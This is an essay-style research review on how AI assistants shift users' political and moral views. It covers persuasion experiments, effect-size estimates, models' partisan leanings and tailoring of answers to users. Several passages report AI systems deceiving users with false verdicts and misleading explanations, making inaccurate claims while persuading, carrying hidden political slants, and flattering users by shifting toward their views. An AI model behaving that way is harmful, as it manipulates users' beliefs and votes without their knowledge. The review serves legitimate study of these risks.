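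Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the heavier partisan warning it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and with the lighter one it fell by 23% less. The general warning about bias made practically no difference. Among people who had agreed strongly at the start, 34.4% reversed their view entirely without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the heavier partisan warning.

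ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the partisan warnings must have worked by changing how people approached it. People were apparently untroubled by a warning of unspecified bias, and became resistant only when told that ChatGPT was biased against their own side. Zaller's model predicts this, because people who saw the partisan warnings had been told to expect a conflict with their loyalties. It follows that part of ChatGPT's influence on people who saw no warning came from their seeing it as neutral, or at least as not belonging to the other party.

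The 28% figure does not measure how much of an assistant's influence comes from its reputation rather than its arguments. The warnings lowered trust only somewhat, and a real scandal might lower it more. People who read the heavier warning also wrote and argued more, so ChatGPT had different objections to answer.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports findings consistent with the result for the general warning. In two experiments with 1,223 people, discrediting AI sources in advance lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article.

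Partisan warnings about AI are already common outside experiments. Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and some left-wing organizers have started a campaign called QuitGPT. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, most of the people who saw no warning did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, so politicians could still do a lot to shape what people think of it.

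If only one party's supporters came to distrust an assistant, its corrections could widen the gap between the parties even while moving both sides in the same direction. Suppose both parties' supporters start with the same average belief in a misconception, and only one side has heard the heavier warning. By DiGiuseppe and Robison's figures, the two sides would end up 0.34 points apart after the correction.

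### Verdicts without reasons

An assistant that states its position and nothing else is the closest parallel to a party cue. Few experiments have tested this, and the best-known ones use the trolley problem.

In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answer depended on how they worded the question (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They then showed each of their American participants one of these answers and asked them to judge a similar dilemma, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. The advice swayed people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. Cohen's students had also underestimated their party's influence on them.

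Those answers came with arguments, so the experiment couldn't show whether people followed the advice or its reasoning. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) therefore repeated the bridge dilemma and deleted the arguments for half the participants. They also told half that the advice came from a "moral advisor" rather than ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger.

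| Adviser | Reasons included? | Advice was to push | Advice was not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Adding arguments to the advice had no detectable effect. A single sentence of advice from ChatGPT made a difference of 54 percentage points, compared with 43 when it came with reasons, and the differences between the versions could easily be due to chance. But Krügel and colleagues had themselves called ChatGPT's 2022 arguments well phrased but not particularly deep, and a current assistant would probably argue better. The researchers also counted only people who could afterwards say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was, which leaves out anyone who barely noticed it.

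The adviser's identity also made little difference, which is odd if this is cue-taking. Cohen's students moved toward one party and away from the other, but Krügel's participants moved just as readily toward an unnamed moral advisor as toward ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that gets them out of it, and then persuade themselves that the advice was sound. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) offers some support for this. Across two studies with 1,925 participants, ChatGPT's advice influenced some but not all decisions, about as much as an expert's did. People who worried more about making mistakes were easier to sway with either kind of advice, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

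Verdicts without explanations also change factual beliefs. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an AI system told people that false headlines were true and true ones were false. The verdict alone raised belief in the false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in the true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict accounted for about 70% of the total effect.

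*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) gives more reason to think that content matters. The study kept the source the same and varied how detailed and how confident the AI's replies were. Its 304 participants changed their beliefs more when replies contained more facts, statistics and citations. The size of the change also depended on whether the question was one of fact or opinion. Very confident replies still shifted beliefs, but they made fewer people switch sides than moderately confident ones did.

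More recent work on moral advice has mostly moved away from testing verdicts given without reasons. For example, in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. People's moral leanings shifted toward the chatbot's, and the shift was still present two weeks later. But the chatbot argued its case throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what effect its verdicts would have had alone.

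Voting advice applications, which millions of Europeans use, are a more political example. These websites ask voters for their views on a list of issues and then name the party that matches best. In experiments during the 2024 UK election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that seeing the match shifted people's preferences toward the recommended party. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found a significant effect on vote choice. By contrast, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave voters balanced information. They learned where the parties stood but did not change their opinions of them. Naming a best match may therefore matter, though the tools differ in other ways. The match also depends on each voter's answers,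 so it moves different people toward different parties rather than all toward one.

### What people say about trusting AI

People can come to trust an AI source on politics. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that took its facts from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections. In a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their own preferred source of election information, they felt less hostile toward the other party and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. Some of this trust may have been in Ballotpedia's facts rather than in the AI. A national survey in *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) found that many American adults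 were open to using AI for voter information but worried about accuracy and bias.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans who had seen no warning were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, but ChatGPT still changed minds in both parties.

People often respond to AI more favorably than they say they will, so even a survey that ranked assistants beside newspapers, parties and experts would leave their influence uncertain. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a New York Times column. When participants had seen only the dilemmas, 72.6% said they would want advice from a human expert over ChatGPT. After reading both the columnist's answer and an AI's, 53.2% preferred the columnist's when told who wrote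 each, and 46.3% did when not told. Krügel's participants also rated ChatGPT below the moral advisor for moral authority but followed its advice about as often.

People who trust AI are sometimes more influenced by it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes toward their slant. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI, but summaries that stressed harms had about the same effect whatever people thought of AI. People who trust AI also differ from others in many other ways, so the study doesn't show that trust caused the larger effect.

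### Taking an assistant's word for the facts

Much of this evidence fits something between blind deference and a careful weighing of arguments. When Claude told Scott Alexander that an accreditor had put the colleges on probation, it gave him a reason to vote against Measure A. A reader who acts on that reason is responding to information, but is also trusting that Claude got it right, and most readers won't check. This trust would explain why people who suspected ChatGPT of favoring the other party learned less from the same kind of conversation. It would also explain why labels usually matter so little, if readers trust almost any calm text full of evidence, whoever they think wrote it.

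There is much less evidence for cue-taking in the strict sense, where people adopt a position because the assistant holds it. That evidence comes from experiments on trolley problems and news headlines, none of which tested whether reading "Claude leans yes" would change a vote on a real policy. An assistant that didn't state its own position would still have most of the influence found in the political experiments, because people in those experiments were responding to evidence the assistant had chosen.

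## How far do assistants move political and moral views?

An assistant told to argue for a position typically moves people by around 10 points on a 100-point scale in one conversation. Without such instructions, its average effect on political opinions is much smaller and may be close to zero. Most published experiments test persuasion, but most people use assistants that haven't been told to persuade them.

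To compare the two, it helps to put a number on the weight, w, that users give the assistant:

w = (opinion after − opinion before) / (assistant's position − opinion before)

Suppose a voter's support for Measure A is 40 out of 100, the assistant's answer amounts to a position of 60, and she ends up at 42. She has moved 2 of a possible 20 points, so w is 0.1. If the assistant had argued for 100, the same weight would have moved her 6 points. Persuasion experiments can therefore find larger effects than everyday answers would produce, even if users give the same weight to both kinds of answer.

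The weights below are rough because researchers rarely report the assistant's position on the scale they use for participants. They are based on the assumption that an assistant arguing for one side is at the end of the scale and that the average participant starts in the middle, unless the text gives another starting point.

### Assistants told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The models were instructed to persuade people of a particular position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points toward the model's position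 on a 100-point scale. Those who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points.

The average effect implies a weight of about 0.19. If the people who disagreed started at around 25, their weight was about 0.20, so people may have moved a similar fraction of the way wherever they started. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained, which leaves a lasting weight of 0.07 or 0.08.

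A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the user added less than half a point.

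Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had fine-tuned them differently. A company could therefore change how persuasive its assistant is with a routine update, even without meaning to.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using all the most effective methods would move people's views by 15.9 points. It would also make 22 factual claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped, since one model made more false claims when told to make up information but was no more persuasive.

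Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, using models of roughly the same generation as Hackenburg's. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 American participants talked to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Harris, and they knew it would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later.

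*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes. If those voters started 90 points away from full support for her, they moved only about 4% of the way, a weight of about 0.04. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs produced a double-digit shift. Voters had heard far more about Trump than about the measure, and few would have had a party position on psychedelics to rely on.

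Chatbots changed voting intentions more in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates. In Canada, those whose chatbot supported Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot supported his opponent. The difference was 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland and 3.1 points for Harris in the United States. Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so a single chatbot's effect was smaller.

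### Are assistants more persuasive than people?

Whether AI persuades better than human campaigns seems to depend on the model and how much it writes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants living in the country illegally should be eligible for lower in-state college tuition. It raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Five weeks later, the effects were still 0.21 and 0.20 points. In the second experiment, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

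Newer models were more persuasive. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Conversations about the same tuition proposal raised the share of people in favor by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human video. In November, they tested four models on 6,157 people, with each model arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the share in support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

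These results may reflect better arguments, but the newer models also wrote much more and received different instructions. Claude chatbots in the 2025 experiments typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, while the models in the later experiments typically wrote 614 in August and 757 in November.

All four models in the November experiment shifted opinion more when they argued for the more liberal position. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 26.2 points when it argued for a higher minimum wage or cheaper tuition for immigrants, and by 11.8 when it argued against them. If assistants generally did this, average opinion could drift left even if both sides used them equally. However, the people who heard the liberal arguments were those who had opposed the policies, and they may simply have been easier to persuade. Two issues are also too few to show a general pattern.

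### Do facts do the persuading?

An assistant's everyday answers are full of facts but rarely urge the user to do anything. If facts are what persuade people, these answers could influence users even when they aren't meant to persuade.

The evidence that chatbots are more persuasive when they use facts is mixed. Hackenburg's experiments support the claim, as does part of Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment. The share of people intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points when the chatbot supporting him could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when it was told not to. The chatbot supporting Carney, though, did not have significantly less influence on vote choice without facts.

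Chen and colleagues tested Hackenburg's instruction to argue with information on newer models from 2025 and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When told simply to persuade, GPT-5 often suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. Shifts were larger in conversations with more of these suggestions, but not in those with more named sources and numbers. The researchers didn't vary these features at random, so a model may have suggested calling a representative because the user was already starting to agree. Chen and colleagues also point out that forbidding a model to use facts, as Lin's team did, may make it worse at arguing in general.

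Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's much larger study found a clear advantage for conversation but only a small one for customization. Even so, single messages had most of the persuasive effect of conversation. By the percentages above, a one-sided 200-word text by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7 points, a weight of roughly 0.14.

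### Assistants with a hidden slant

A company, government or campaign could give an assistant a political leaning without telling its users. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such a leaning on 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old. Hidden instructions made it liberal for one group and conservative for another, while a third group talked to it without a slant.

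In one task, participants discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favorable to conservative proposals than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Members of both parties became less favorable to those proposals after talking to the liberal chatbot. Participants mostly used the chatbots like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

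In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four public services and received feedback on their plans. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Fisher and colleagues measured these changes immediately. People who noticed the bias were no less affected by it.

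The autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci's team show that an assistant's slant can also influence users through their own writing. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an earlier version in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

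In the later experiments, participants moved by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That would be a weight of about 0.25, although the figure is rounded and comes from a news summary. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the suggestions had more effect as autocomplete than as static text. Scientific American reported that the shift appeared even among people who used none of the suggested text, so copying can't fully explain it. Warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference, and most participants did not realize that the assistant was biased.

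*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on slanted chatbots because it compares the same models with and without a slant. The current version of the experiment includes models as recent as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.3, as well as older ones such as GPT-4o. The 1,523 American participants said whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On some topics, they first talked with a model for three minutes.

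Some models had a mild hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The models instructed to argue for a side shifted people toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than the others did. If people start evenly split, that shift corresponds to a weight of about 0.2, similar to that in the experiments on open persuasion.

### Assistants left at their default

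The same models had no detectable effect when they were not instructed to argue a side. Aldahoul and colleagues had chosen models that gave conservative or liberal answers to survey questions about each topic. They estimated that people moved 0.2 percentage points away from the side the model favored. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.82 to 1.17. The upper end corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 points toward the model's side. If the models had clearly taken sides, that would imply a weight of at most about 0.03.

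They may not have taken sides, though. Natural conversations ended on the side the researchers had assigned to the model only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when the model was told to argue for it. A model can pick the liberal option when a survey question forces it to choose, yet give a balanced answer to someone who asks about gun control. Balanced answers would have left users little distance to move, so a null result would be compatible with a fairly large w. The experiment is better evidence that opinions shift little than that people give default answers no weight.

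The models didn't push everyone in the same direction either. People who talked with a conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning model held opinions no different from those of people who had a deliberately balanced conversation or no conversation. But one yes-or-no answer per topic can miss small changes, such as a move from strongly opposing a tax to mildly opposing it.

Participants also moved about 6 percentage points less when a model argued against their own party. This differs from Hackenburg's result, in which people who disagreed moved furthest, and from what Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted. If the finding is right, using a single weight for everyone will overstate how far assistants move the two parties toward each other.

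In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in Britain to research climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19 policy, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). On seven-point scales, both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and the changes were about as large with chatbots as with search engines.

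People also agreed more with progressive statements, and less with conservative ones, on the topics they had researched. This change was about a third as large as their general preference for progressive statements, and it was nearly identical for chatbots and web search. For people who would otherwise have searched the web, a default assistant may therefore have almost no added effect on average opinion, even if the conversations change their minds. Comparing averages can't show whether chatbot users end up with more similar views than people who search the web.

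In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no additional change in beliefs. This result probably looks inconsistent with every persuasion experiment above because the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects in opposite directions would have cancelled out in the average.

A default answer can still move people when they know little about the subject. Fisher's neutral chatbot refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political quiz. Yet it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on two obscure topics that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and a wildlife law called the Lacey Act. The liberal chatbot moved them no further than the neutral one did. This needn't be a sign of bias, because people may like a law once they learn what it does. For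 forecasting, the cause matters less than the shared direction of the shift, which followed an answer nobody had slanted.

Experiments on moral dilemmas have found much larger effects. In the bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, participants read one of two opposing one-sentence verdicts, taken from answers ChatGPT had given without being told to persuade. The two groups' judgments differed by 54 percentage points. The difference would have been 100 points if everyone had followed the advice, so the weight was about 0.54. But people deciding on a tax have more to go on than those participants did, and the assistant may not give them a verdict. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues can't provide a default weight because its chatbots argued for a particular moral approach.

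### What weight does a default answer carry?

The table compares the main results. For binary outcomes, the weight is the net number of people who switched divided by the number who could have switched. This is only loosely comparable with movement along a scale.

| Experiment and models | Sample | Immediate effect | What remained later | Rough w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Told to persuade** | | | | |
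| Hackenburg and colleagues: 19 models up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | 76,977 | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) | 0.19 |
| Lin and colleagues: US presidential election | 2,306 | 2–3 points out of 100 | About a third after a month | 0.04 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,198 | 0.36 on a 5-point scale | 0.21 after five weeks | 0.18 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4 | 6,157 | 12–19 percentage points | Not measured | 0.12–0.19 |
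| **Hidden slant** | | | | |
| Fisher and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 299 | Up to 6.6 points of a budget | Not measured | Unclear |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues: autocomplete | 2,582 | About 0.5 on a 5-point scale | No figure | 0.25 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues: models up to Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.3 | 1,523 | 10.6 percentage points more than at default | Not measured | 0.2 |
| **Default** | | | | |
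| Aldahoul and colleagues: the same models | 1,523 | −0.2 percentage points | Not measured | 0–0.03 if the models took sides |
| Luettgau and colleagues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | 1,147 | Same as web search | Not measured | Unclear |

The weight of 0.2 from the persuasion experiments is too high for ordinary use. The models in those experiments left out or rebutted opposing arguments, which an assistant's default answer usually includes. Participants also spent several minutes on an issue the researchers had picked, often one on which opinion was not already lopsided, and then reported their views before anyone could challenge what the model had said. Chen and colleagues note that campaigns would struggle to get voters into such conversations. People who ask ChatGPT about a ballot measure start the conversation themselves, but they may read one answer and leave.

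The 7-point effect of a single one-sided message, which implied a weight of 0.14, is a better starting point for an upper limit, since most people who ask about a measure will read about that much text. Adding the other side's arguments should lower the weight, so 0.1 is a reasonable upper limit for a default answer on a policy question. The lower limit is zero, which fits the only direct test. A sensible central guess is 0.03, which is small enough to fit Aldahoul's result but allows for some influence on less familiar questions. If about 40% of the effect lasts a month, as it did with GPT-4o, the lasting weight would be between 0 and 0.04, with a central guess of about 0.01.

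Single-session experiments could also underestimate the weight. People return to the same assistant, and Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that repeated use could renew or compound a shift too small for them to detect. If each of ten answers on an issue closed 3% of the remaining distance and nothing faded in between, the user would move 26% of the way. With a lasting weight of 0.012 per answer, the user would move 11% of the way. Few people ask about the same tax ten times, but they may ask ten questions about crime or immigration and get answers with a similar emphasis.

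*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence that repetition matters, though its task had no political content. Across 300 rounds, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's judgment. They changed their answer in about 33% of the rounds when the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. Political opinions are harder to change than snap judgments about faces.

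Real users also choose when to ask. An experiment assigns the topic of immigration to people who settled their views on it years ago. A voter who asks Claude about a college tax probably hasn't decided yet, so a weight near 0.1 is more plausible for her than one near zero, and an explicit verdict might raise it. On an issue she already knows well, even a weight of 0.03 may be too high. At 0.03, a voter who starts at 40 and reads an answer equivalent to a position of 60 moves by 0.6 points, and about a quarter of a point remains a month later.

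## Do assistants give everyone the same answer?

Different assistants give similar answers to broad political questions, usually somewhat to the left of the American public. Grok is the main exception. Assistants agree much less about how to vote on a particular measure. Each assistant also gives different people different answers, because it shifts partway toward a user's views once it has some sign of them.

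Suppose Claude supported Measure A and ChatGPT opposed it. Their effects on average opinion would roughly cancel out. If both supported it, but only when talking to people who already supported it, they would change few votes.

### Why products might agree

Companies build assistants in much the same way. They first train a model on huge collections of text, which overlap because much of the text comes from the same public web. They then train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for replies that get high ratings from people, or from other models used in their place. Many assistants also search the web before answering, so they may draw on the same pages.

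The feedback training seems to matter most for political slant. Aldahoul and colleagues gave policy questions from a large American election survey to three models before and after this stage: Falcon 3 from the United Arab Emirates, Llama 3.1 from the United States and Qwen 2.5 from China. Before the training, the models were mostly near the political center, with a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Afterwards, all three gave answers close to those of people who call themselves strong Democrats. The comparison covers only three families of fairly old models, but they ended up with similar political slants even though their developers work in different countries.

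### How closely they agree

The simplest way to audit a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire and make it pick an answer. This is easy to run and repeat, but few people talk to assistants that way. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test, *IssueBench*, from real conversations. They combined 212 political issues with thousands of writing requests, such as "write a blog about", to make prompts. They then used a language model to classify each reply as for, against or neutral on the issue.

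Each of the eight models tested in November 2024 had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its replies on an issue took the same stance. GPT-4o-mini was usually neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favored gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions. The models also took nearly identical stances. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of stances) to 1 (no overlap), the two least similar models were 0.02 apart on average.

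On 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. They sometimes went further than either party, for example by consistently opposing the death penalty, which divided Democrats almost evenly. Developers may not have intended these leanings. The researchers point out that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it.

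*IssueBench* did not include Claude, Gemini or Grok, and newer models differ more in how often they take sides. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) applied a similar test to 107 propositions for this year's Swedish election. GPT had a clear tendency on 78.5% of the propositions, but it was nearly always toward neutrality. DeepSeek had a clear tendency on only 45.8%.

Models also look more alike on some questions than on others. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to answer 46 survey questions as an American voter, vote on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, and decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases. On the survey questions, every model fell on the Democratic side. On the bills, the models spread across nearly the whole distance between the two parties, and on both bills and cases they often switched between the Democratic and Republican sides. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest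 that the text of a bill or case rarely makes it obvious which side is the liberal one. If so, models agree most when the wording makes the ideological choice clear.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar difference in Switzerland. He gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that parliamentary candidates had also answered. The leading models from 19 families agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did, with average agreement scores of 92.3 and 88.6 out of 100. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of Swiss voters 97.9% of the time, and Grok 4.20 only 60.4%. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and a Mistral model on 40, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. The models' questionnaire answers didn't predict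 how they would vote.

GPT-5.4's score may partly reflect memorized results, since its training data could have included the outcomes of many of these referendums. Even so, the models disagree widely, and Measure A is more like a Swiss referendum than a questionnaire. Because the measure renews an existing tax, it isn't obvious whether a model that tends to oppose change would support it.

A model also can't give a balanced answer in one word. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore took about 1,000 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other models rated 64% to 80% of the answers as neutral, depending on the model that gave them. The rest were more often liberal than conservative for every model, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and up to 24 for Mistral Large 3. The judges disagreed fairly often, so small differences between models mean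 little. Still, the answers people get appear to be much less partisan than the questionnaires suggest.

### Grok and the Chinese models

Grok is the clearest exception to the general liberal slant, though it isn't consistently conservative. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which put eight models through role-play scenarios, seven scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Grok's average was slightly conservative, but its scores varied so much that the average wasn't significantly different from zero. In the replayed ChatGPT conversations, Grok gave conservative answers 13.4% of the time, more than any other model, but it gave liberal ones 20.4% of the time. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. On the American survey questions, Grok models were the most conservative on average but were still on the Democratic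 side.

Chinese models differ from other models mainly on China. The Qwen model in *IssueBench* often wrote favorably about China's political system and neutrally about its internet restrictions, while the others were more critical. But Barmettler found no significant difference between Chinese and Western models on Swiss policy, and in the replayed conversations DeepSeek and Qwen leaned liberal like the others. One likely reason for the difference on China is that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity.

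The language of a question can affect the answer more than the country where the model was developed. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including Tibet and Kashmir, and found that changing the language shifted their stances more than any other change to the prompt. In Barmettler's study of referendums, the Mistral model gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages only 50% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 98% of the time. People who share a language are therefore more likely to get the same answers than people in different countries who use the same product.

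### Voting advice in Japan

An assistant's voting advice combines its own slant with whatever it finds online. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested this in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. They created 36,300 voter profiles, most of which gave a view on one of 12 policy issues, and asked five models to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

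Models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communist Party to profiles that opposed amending the constitution than to profiles that gave no policy view, even though other parties, including Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on the issue. When profiles supported an amendment, the models mostly shifted toward the governing Liberal Democratic Party, with the chance of recommending it rising by 50 to 68 points. Two of the five models were the same version of Grok with different search tools, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. But Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern a month later in four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

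They attribute the shift toward the Communists to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper on a website that anyone can read, while major Japanese news organizations block AI companies from collecting their pages, and models often classified the party's paper as news. This explanation is plausible but not proven. The Grok models cited national newspapers far more than party websites, yet one of them showed the largest shift. What the models learned in training could also have contributed.

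This would bring public opinion together within each side more than across the country. Left-leaning voters who might have split between several parties would hear the same recommendation, while right-leaning voters would hear a different one. Hall and Miyazaki recommend that election commissions publish party positions in machine-readable form, according to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*. Better data would probably make the advice more accurate, but if every assistant used the same database, their advice could also become even more alike.

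### Answers that follow the user

Adaptation, s, is how strongly the assistant's position follows the user's:

s = (answer given to this user − default answer) / (user's position − default answer)

Suppose an assistant's default answer on Measure A amounts to a position of 60 out of 100. It learns that a voter is at 20, and its answer to her amounts to 48. The assistant has moved 12 of the 40 points between them, so s is 0.3. If she gives the answer a weight of 0.1, she moves up by 2.8 points instead of the 4 she would have moved with the default answer. If s were 1, the assistant would agree with her completely and she wouldn't move.

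*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for estimating s. The researchers gave models survey questions on contentious topics, along with short biographies of the person asking. When a biography described a liberal or a conservative, the answers shifted toward that side. On a five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and 1.48 for the most adaptable model, Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

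If the liberal and conservative users were at opposite ends of the scale, four points apart, s would be about 0.15 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT and 0.37 for Qwen. Most liberals and conservatives are closer together than that. If they were two points apart, those values would double, so 0.3 is a reasonable figure for a leading assistant that knows the user's politics.

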